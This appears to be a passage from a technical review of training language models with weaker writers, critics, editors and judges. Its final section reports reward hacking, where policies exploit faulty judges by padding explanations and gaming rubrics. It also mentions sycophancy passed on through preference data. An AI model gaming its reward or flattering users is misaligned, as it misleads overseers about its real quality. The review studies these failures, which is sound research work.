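The recipe ranks responses by a rule that the larger model's response is better. To test this rule, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs written by Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of them. The policy averaged 63.4 when trained on the rule's labels and 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's, so ranking with a frontier model brought no overall benefit.

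If GPT-4o were always right and the rule's mistakes were random, the rule would keep 61% of the signal in GPT-4o's labels and need about 2.7 times as many pairs for the same precision. But there were plenty of pairs. In their main experiments, Geng and colleagues found that training on part of a dataset was typically slightly better than training on all of it, so more precise labels would have added little. Scores on individual benchmarks did differ. GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score than the rule's on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and a lower one on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

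With the writers fixed, replacing GPT-4o with the rule as the ranker changed the average by 0.5 points, and the five judges in the Tülu 3 comparison were within 0.7 points of each other. With the rule fixed, averages for the three small pairs of writers ranged from 59.3 to 63.4, or 4.1 points. Part of that range comes from the best pair's extra runs, and one pair included a very weak model, but this rough comparison still suggests that the writers matter more than the ranker.

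How much the ranker matters also depends on the gap between the writers. A crude rule or a small judge can order most pairs correctly when one writer is much better than the other. If the writers are about equally good, the ranker has to detect small differences, so a stronger ranker is more likely to help. Ranking responses by the size of the model that wrote them also requires larger models to be reliably better, which is often not true across model families. For example, Gemma 2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5 4B on the benchmarks used in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026).

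### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also proved, in a much simpler setting, that learning from two weak teachers can work. A student model sorts random inputs into two classes. The student, the teachers and the correct rule are each represented by an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. The cosine $\alpha$ of that angle is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random. A model with 80% accuracy has a cosine of 0.81.

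For each input, training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's answer. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, it moves in the direction given by subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better teacher's, with both arrows scaled to the same length. The student improves, provided training is short enough, if

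$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Each $e$ represents a model's errors, and is the part of its scaled arrow at right angles to the correct arrow. The angle brackets measure how much two sets of errors point in the same direction.

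The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the gap between the teachers rather than on how good either one is, and shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy. The right side is positive when the student's errors resemble the better teacher's more than the worse teacher's. Training then reinforces the student's mistakes, and the condition fails if this effect outweighs the useful signal.

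The researchers argue that this rarely happens when the teachers' errors are random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random arrows are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy improve a student with 80% accuracy.

Real language models probably don't meet this assumption. They learn from overlapping text, and Hossain and colleagues found that more accurate judges can have more mistakes in common. If the better writer shares one of the policy's misconceptions and the worse writer doesn't, preference training could strengthen that misconception.

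The theorem also guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. In the example above, if all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, the formula gives the student a peak accuracy of only 80.2%. With further training, accuracy falls towards 57%, because the student increasingly learns the differences between the teachers' errors. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel, and long training leads to an accuracy of about 85% instead. This may be one reason to pair two models from the same family, though the theorem doesn't show that language models behave this way.

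### When the writers also differ in style

Two language models differ in more than quality, even when they come from the same family. If one model writes every chosen response, any habit that sets it apart also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues calculated how well a rule could pick the chosen response by looking only at one such habit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

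where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are how often the chosen and rejected writers show the habit. If the chosen writer uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the rejected writer in 20%, the presence of bullet points picks the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut. Using many writers does, because the same model can then write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another.

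One experiment started with the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which many models had written the responses and an LLM judge had ranked them. It kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, labelling the larger model's response as preferred, and repeated this for five pairs. Training on the original data raised the OLMo model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on data from a single pair changed it by an average of −0.14 points across the five pairs, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gained an average of 2.2 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.4 from pairs written by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

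The training records suggest that the policies learned a shortcut. With single pairs, their accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses was about 27 percentage points higher than with the original data, but their benchmark scores barely improved. Length was one obvious cue. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs.

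Formatting also distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, in answers to school mathematics problems. They tested it on two pairs of writers, one of which wrote answers of almost equal length. The classifier scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

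This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and train again. The original data also had different writers and a judge, so the comparison changes several things at once. A further test changed fewer things. It used responses from nine models and no judge, and the response from the model with the higher benchmark scores counted as better. Across four policies, the average gain rose from 0.4 points with single pairs to 1.0, compared with 2.5 for the original data. More varied writers closed just over a quarter of the gap, and the judge may account for some of the rest.

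These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that a single pair matched the OLMo 2 preference data for a policy with 7 billion parameters. The difference may be partly due to the pairs used. In Geng's experiments, Qwen 2.5 3B's chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 against 776 tokens, or word pieces), so the policy could not gain simply by writing more. Curci and colleagues did not test that pair or the Tülu policy.

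The two teams also tuned training differently. Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data, whereas Geng and colleagues picked the best of several runs, which makes a high score more likely. With single pairs, Curci and colleagues needed much lower learning rates than usual, because the usual rates could leave the policy worse than before training. A developer who reuses the recipe with new writers will probably need to retune it and could still gain nothing.

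Preference pairs may also pass on less visible habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on neutral data can pick up a tendency to agree with users. Its tests include pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

### Adoption in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the same two Qwen3 models when it adopted delta learning for its next family of open models. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses is far from weak, so the team adopted the wide quality gap between chosen and rejected responses but did not use a weak model to write the chosen ones.

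For the reasoning version, the team found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the policy worse, much as imitation had in the earlier experiments. Training the 7-billion-parameter policy to prefer those responses over Qwen3 0.6B's raised its average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7, though its IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the IFEval score again and brought the average to 74.1, compared with 71.9 when the team skipped the preference stage.

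For the version without long reasoning, the team compared several sources of preference data on a 7-billion-parameter policy, averaging scores over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer writers, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the lowest-scoring response | 57.4 |
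| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using better writers brought no improvement over the older data. The team suspects that the newer writers were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Making the rejected responses worse while keeping the same judge added 2.0 points. The first upgrade changed the judge and the writers together, so it doesn't show what a better judge alone would have done.

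Combining both sources worked best, but one benchmark accounts for much of the advantage. The score on BigBenchHard, a test of reasoning, rose from 49.5 with the Qwen3 pairs alone to 66.9 with both sources. Without that benchmark, the combined data's lead over the Qwen3 pairs shrinks from 2.8 points to about 1.

The Olmo team also had to control the side effects of a wide gap. The chosen responses in its data tended to be longer, whether GPT-4.1 or the size rule had picked them, so for chat prompts the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. It also limited training, because scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

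The judge was still useful alongside the size rule. The Qwen3 pairs gave a much higher MATH score than the best judged pairs (79.1 against 72.6), but they lowered the policy's IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6. Adding the judged pairs brought it back to 83.0.

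## What is lost when a weaker model writes critiques and edits?

A weak critic usually does less damage than a weak editor. When researchers vary the size of one model at a time, the critic's size makes a modest difference, but a very small editor can make a response worse. A small critic trained on the results of its own critiques can outperform a much larger one that was only prompted. However, only a few of these experiments go on to train a policy on the edited responses.

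### Why editing is harder than ranking

A model can rank two responses correctly for the wrong reason, but to improve a response it has to find a real fault, describe it correctly, repair it and leave the rest alone.

Suppose a user asks to scale a recipe from four people to six. The recipe has 200 g of rice, 300 ml of stock and 40 g of butter, and the policy answers with 300 g, 450 ml and 50 g. The critic correctly points out that the butter should be 60 g. The editor fixes the butter but also multiplies the other two amounts by 1.5 again, giving 450 g of rice and 675 ml of stock. The response now has two wrong amounts instead of one. If the edit becomes an SFT target, the policy learns to imitate both errors. If it becomes the chosen response in a preference pair with the original, DPO trains the policy to favour the worse answer.

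Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe revision by how often it turns wrong answers into right ones and how often it does the reverse. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are right, and revision fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, the share that is right afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

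An editor that helps a weak policy can harm a stronger one. For example, an editor that fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones would raise a policy's accuracy from 30% to 41%, but lower it from 80% to 76%. If $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers fixed and $b$ is the fraction of right answers broken, the break-even accuracy is $f/(f+b)$, or 67% here.

### The 2022 test of critiques

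Bai and colleagues tested whether Constitutional AI needed its critique step. They had models of several sizes revise harmful responses, with or without writing a critique first. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored the revisions. Critiques generally improved the small models' revisions but made no noticeable difference for the large ones.

The researchers also read some of their 52-billion-parameter model's critiques and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. One likely reason is that the revision prompt already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, which a capable model could follow without an accurate critique. Accuracy would matter more in a task like correcting a recipe, where the editor needs to know which amount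 is wrong.

The test compared the revisions and did not train separate policies on them. Its score measured only harmlessness. In a related test, each further round of revision made responses less harmful but less helpful. The team kept the critiques in its main pipeline, partly because they made the model's reasoning easier to inspect. It generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.

### Small models that correct themselves

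In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B. After basic instruction training, the model rewrote its answers to harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, and 10,000 of the rewritten answers became the SFT data. GPT-4o then ranked pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, producing 5,000 preference pairs for DPO.

On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the drop coming from the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

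The final model also showed signs of collapse. Some answers ended by repeating the same polite sentences. Zhang traced this to the SFT data, where many of the model's own revisions contained repeated emojis. A model that only ranks responses could not have introduced this flaw.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment tested only one model size. A simple filter for repeated emojis might also have removed the fault. GPT-4o did the ranking, and Zhang evaluated the policy only after both stages, so the results don't show how much of the safety gain came from the small model's edits.

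Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined the critiques and edits more directly. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, 15 from each of six categories. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse by removing a single direction from their activations. Each model then answered, criticised its answer and rewrote it, with no further training.

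The two models based on Llama improved the most. The better of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved little, mainly because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B often identified the harm but then added warnings to the dangerous instructions instead of removing them.

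Recognising harm in a multiple-choice test did not predict good self-critique. Qwen2.5 scored higher than the reasoning version of Llama in six of seven categories on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, yet it was much worse at correcting itself. After the change to its activations, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, although it could still pick out harmful situations from a list. The change damaged Qwen2.5 more than the Llama models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how unmodified versions would compare.

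The rules that guide a critique can also matter. *Statutory AI* (2026) tested critique and revision on several models, with GPT-5 as one of two judges. Vulnerability fell by at least 42 percentage points when the critiques followed constitutional principles, and by at least 52 when they followed legal norms.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) separates writing, criticising and editing most clearly. One Qwen3 model wrote a response, a second criticised it and a third edited it. The researchers varied one model's size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and kept the other two at 32 billion. Each task had between 320 and 500 examples. The table gives the difference between the best and worst final scores, in percentage points.

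| Task | Varying the writer | Varying the critic | Varying the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

A fifth task, filling in a missing sentence of a story, gave the same order. With Gemma 3 models, the critic's size again mattered least on every task, but the writer's size sometimes mattered more than the editor's.

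Even the smallest model's critiques raised the final score on the four tasks in the table by an average of 5 to 11 points compared with revision without a critique. The contrast with Constitutional AI's large models may come from the tasks. An instruction to "remove harmful content" already describes the fault, whereas an instruction to improve a meeting plan doesn't identify which appointment clashes.

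To find out why the critic's size mattered so little, the researchers graded samples of critiques by hand. On logic puzzles, 70% of the largest model's critiques and 64% of the smallest model's were free of misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was finding more errors, but the editor did not always use that information. Each output had a limit of 700 tokens and each response was edited only once, which may have reduced the large critic's advantage.

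Small editors did more harm. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and editor size, the edited responses scored lower than the originals. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures by the smallest editor and found that the critique was not misleading in 41 of them. In those cases, the editor typically changed parts that were already correct, as in the recipe example. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the largest editor ignored. The sample probably overstates the share of failures caused by the editor, because it included only cases where the largest editor had done better with the same critique.

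Critic size may matter more in programming. Xie and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with critics that could see the results of running its code. A 7-billion-parameter critic brought no improvement, while a 32-billion-parameter critic increased the number of solved problems by 50%. But the reported percentages suggest that the model solved only about ten problems before critique, so the gain may be about five problems.

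### Training the critic and the editor

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected human-written feedback and edits for *HelpSteer3* (2025). More than 7,000 annotators took part, with separate groups writing the feedback and editing the responses. The final data included feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. The team used it to train one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as a critic and another as an editor.

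Editing was difficult for people too. Early on, annotators often ignored the feedback and made their own changes. The first version of the trained editor left about 30% of responses unchanged. Human edits keep most of the original wording, so a model that imitates them can get most words right by copying. The copying stopped after the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward good edits over bad edits and unchanged copies.

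They tested the two models on responses from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an NVIDIA model. With the trained critic and editor, its ArenaHard score rose from 85.0 to 87.0. When Nemotron edited its own responses using the trained critic's feedback, it scored 85.4. When it did both jobs itself, it scored 84.6, slightly below its score without editing. The order of these scores suggests that the editor mattered more than the critic, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval 2, Nemotron was a better editor than the trained model, scoring 66.2 to the trained model's 62.8.

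Wang and colleagues also trained policies on edited text. An expanded version of their system wrote eight drafts for each of about 22,000 prompts, criticised and edited them, and selected the best result with a reward model. SFT on these results raised Nemotron's ArenaHard score from 85.0 to 88.4, so a policy can gain from imitating improved versions of its own drafts. Much of this gain may come from the selection step, since choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts already gave 88.5. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.3 to 55.5, but it was also learning from a stronger model, and its answers more than doubled in length. All the critics and editors in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well smaller ones would do.

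Critics for programming are cheaper to train, because a computer can test whether their advice worked. Xie and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as a critic on about 18,800 programming problems. They first used SFT on critiques that the model had written with access to test results. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic when the revised program passed its tests. The table shows results as percentages of all problems in CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The original Qwen2.5-Coder, without critic training, wrote and revised the programs.

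| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after SFT | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after SFT and reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The critic's ability to spot faults improved largely separately from its ability to give advice that leads to a repair. SFT raised its F1 score for telling correct programs from faulty ones, which balances missed faults against false alarms, from 61.2 to 68.6. But its advice led to no more solved problems, because the programmer broke more correct programs while fixing more faulty ones. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 score only to 69.1, but it raised the share of solved problems by 3.4 points.

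The trained critic beat GPT-4o because its advice broke fewer correct programs, not because it fixed more faulty ones. It also helped when GPT-4o, a stronger programmer, wrote the programs, raising the share solved from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o solved fewer problems with the trained critic's advice (33.4%) than with advice from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%).

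Other studies also show that training a critic can matter more than its size. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to critique outperformed one with 70 billion that was not, and training helped most in mathematics and programming. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a programmer model and a critic model together, and let the programmer use the critic's signal only when that signal agreed with the results of running the code. This worked better than prompted reviewer models across eight programming benchmarks.

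*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a model trained only to judge programs was worse at writing them than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Mixing the two kinds of training gave the best result, 2.4 points above ordinary reinforcement learning on LiveCodeBench.

### When a policy learns from the revisions

Chat and creative writing have no automatic tests, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote a response and revised it after reading a critique. If the judge preferred the revision, the pair could enter the DPO data, with the revision as the chosen response and the first draft as the rejected one. The researchers varied only the critic and kept the number of pairs fixed.

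On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, the policy scored 72.3 before training. Training with critiques from a prompted gpt-oss-120b raised the score to 75.4, and training with critiques from a trained Qwen3-8B raised it to 76.0. When the small critic was retrained as the policy changed, the score reached 76.7. Three people compared responses to 50 prompts. A majority of them preferred the policy from the trained small critic 35 times and the one from gpt-oss-120b seven times, with seven ties.

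Training the small critic still required a more capable model, but to judge critiques rather than write them. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the policy revised the draft after each one. Gpt-oss-120b then scored whether the critique had identified a real weakness, whether the policy had followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft had improved.

A separate test shows that much of the improvement after a critique can come from revision alone. Before any DPO, revising without a critique raised the policy's WritingBench score by 0.97 points, while revising with a critique from gpt-oss-120b raised it by 1.49. About two thirds of the improvement with the larger critic could have come from trying again. The trained critic's advice raised the score by 2.78 points, but by only 0.55 when the researchers paired each critique with the wrong response.

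The trained critic led gpt-oss-120b by 1.3 points on these immediate revisions and by about 0.6 after DPO. The judge's filter may explain part of the drop, because it removed failed revisions caused by either critic. The same check would catch the faulty recipe. A developer with a weak editor can have a judge compare each edit with the original and discard any that made it worse. Part of the harder job then becomes ranking.

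A critic can help even when it is weaker than the policy. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini critiqued answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. A question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, revision after these critiques raised the share solved from 83.8% to 90.4%. When the critiques were instead reused ones that had previously turned right answers into wrong ones, the share fell to 83.3%. On IFEval, however, revision after such bad critiques still scored 10 points higher than answering without revision, so much of the gain there probably came from having a second try.

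Jin and colleagues then trained policies to answer as they would after reading a critique, but without being shown one. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a smaller Qwen3 policy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so it relied on known answers to remove the weak critic's mistakes.

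### Replacing a frontier critic

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on a frontier model's critiques and edits with one trained on an open-weight model's, either on everyday requests or on safety. The closest test is *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025), which trained tool-using AI agents on action sequences that a critic had checked and corrected. Results improved as the critic became more capable, from an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters to one with 32 billion and then GPT-4o. Even the smallest critic produced better agents than earlier methods did. But the critic could see the correct sequence, so it only had to check whether two sequences had the same effect.

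For programming, results from Xie and colleagues allow a direct comparison of prompted critics, though no policy was trained on the revisions. Across three benchmarks, GPT-4o's critiques raised the average score of the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder slightly, from 38.8% to 40.2%, and Qwen's own critiques raised it about half as much, to 39.5%. After five rounds of revision, the score was 40.0% with GPT-4o's critiques but had fallen below its starting point, to 38.3%, with Qwen's own.

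In an older study, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested whether critiques help reward models. They had six models critique the responses in 5,000 human-labelled preference pairs. They then trained reward models to score each response together with its critique, and supplied critiques from the same critic during testing. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs for four of the six critics and two reward models, both trained from base models with no earlier preference training.

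| Source of critiques | Llama 7B reward model | Command 35B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| Command R+ (103B) | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% |

With either reward model, critiques from the open-weight Command R+ produced about three quarters of the gain that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did. Critiques from Llama 2 7B made the smaller reward model perform worse than it did with no critiques. These figures reflect both how well a model critiques responses and how well it ranks them, because a critique that calls one response wrong and the other correct almost reveals which should rank higher.

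The benefit of critiques also depended on the reward model's earlier training. A third reward model started from Command R, which had already gone through preference training, and scored 90.3% on the reasoning pairs without critiques. Critiques from each of the six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, lowered that score. More human labels also reduced the advantage. With 200,000 preference pairs instead of 5,000, a reward model without critiques did about as well overall as one with critiques from Command R+.

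## What happens when a weak judge gives the reward throughout training?

A weak judge can do far more harm when it scores the policy's responses during training than when it ranks a fixed set. Each update makes overrated responses more common, so an error that affects few responses at first may affect most of them later. Larger and more accurate judges usually delay and reduce the damage. But accuracy on a fixed test is as unreliable a guide here as it is for ranking, and judges with almost the same accuracy have produced very different policies.

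### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a judge overrates answers that end with "I have double-checked this", and the starting policy ends 1 answer in 200 that way. In a fixed set of 10,000 preference pairs, only about 100 pairs would contain such an answer. If the judge instead scores answers throughout training, each answer with that ending earns extra reward, so the policy writes more of them, and those earn extra reward too.

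The formula behind DPO gives an idea of how far this can go. If training fully optimises a reward $r$ with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the final probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the "double-checked" answers are no better than the others but score 0.5 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and their share of all answers rises from 0.5% to 43%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, their share reaches 99%. Several of the experiments below use no penalty, so only the length of training limits the change.

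In theory, DPO on fixed pairs aims at the same final policy as training with live scoring, but it learns only from responses already in the dataset. With live scoring, the responses change as the policy does, so training can reach errors in the judge that no test on the starting policy's responses would reveal.

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them. Training subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely. A judge can therefore do a lot of harm by adding two points to only some of the responses in a group, but adding two points to all of them does none.

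### Larger reward models and over-optimisation

The classic evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, whose gold score rose and then fell as they optimised a policy against weaker reward models. They found that a simple formula fits the gold score during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $a$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $b$, which controls the decline, was smaller for larger reward models.

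The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at $d = 2.7$, and the policy has lost its whole gain by $d = 7.4$. If a larger reward model lowers $b$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes later, at $d = 4.5$, and the policy still scores 1.48 at $d = 7.4$. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore make little difference early in training but a large one later. This may be one reason the smallest PaLM 2 model worked well as a live judge for Lee and colleagues, although their experiment did not test longer training.

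Like a larger reward model, more training data improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

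Random scoring errors can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. For each extra point from the judge, the true score then rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If true quality and the judge's error have equal variance, each extra point from the judge corresponds to half a point of true quality. This kind of error shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the falling gold scores must come from another kind of error, or from noise with a different distribution.

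In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of checker error separately. They used programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the requested tool. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. Because the programs' rules were known, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. They trained the policy against various faulty checkers and recorded both the true score and the checker's score.

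One checker gave full marks whenever the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one case cited eight features when only three mattered. By the end of training, the checker gave the policy a score of 0.940, but the policy's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

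Random errors in identifying which features the policy had cited only weakened learning, and errors that preserved the ranking of responses did no harm. In the original runs, a checker that was too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as one that was too harsh, at the same rate of wrong choices between two explanations. Padding also did damage in all ten repeat runs, though the amount varied. The test covers one narrow task, but it supports the distinction between random and systematic errors that also applies to fixed labels.

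Larger reward models also seem to help outside text. *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking in image and video generation as its reward model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

### A weaker and a stronger judge on the same task

The most direct comparison of current practical interest comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. During training, a judge model checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

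Possible judges were first compared by how often each agreed with the majority of a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on whether an answer met a criterion.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini as the weak judge and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. They then took the criteria that each judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

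With GPT-4o mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress came from answers that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited with meeting the criteria. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. Overall, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b.

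Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the stronger judge made them less often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated a point as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a claim that was only roughly on the right topic.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The difference at the peak was small, so stopping the first policy's training there would have avoided much of the loss. But the weak judge's own scores kept rising, so they could not be used to decide when to stop.

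The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again rose by about 25 percentage points, from about 39%.

A better judge could not make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

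The stronger judge still reduced this damage. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 1 to 7. On scientific questions, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b. The team trained one policy for each combination of judge and subject, so chance could explain some of these differences. The panel also consists of language models, although it agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

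### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that gives the reward during training produces better policies when it reasons before scoring. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge supplied the reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 GRPO steps.

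The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The last column describes how the policies' gold scores changed late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
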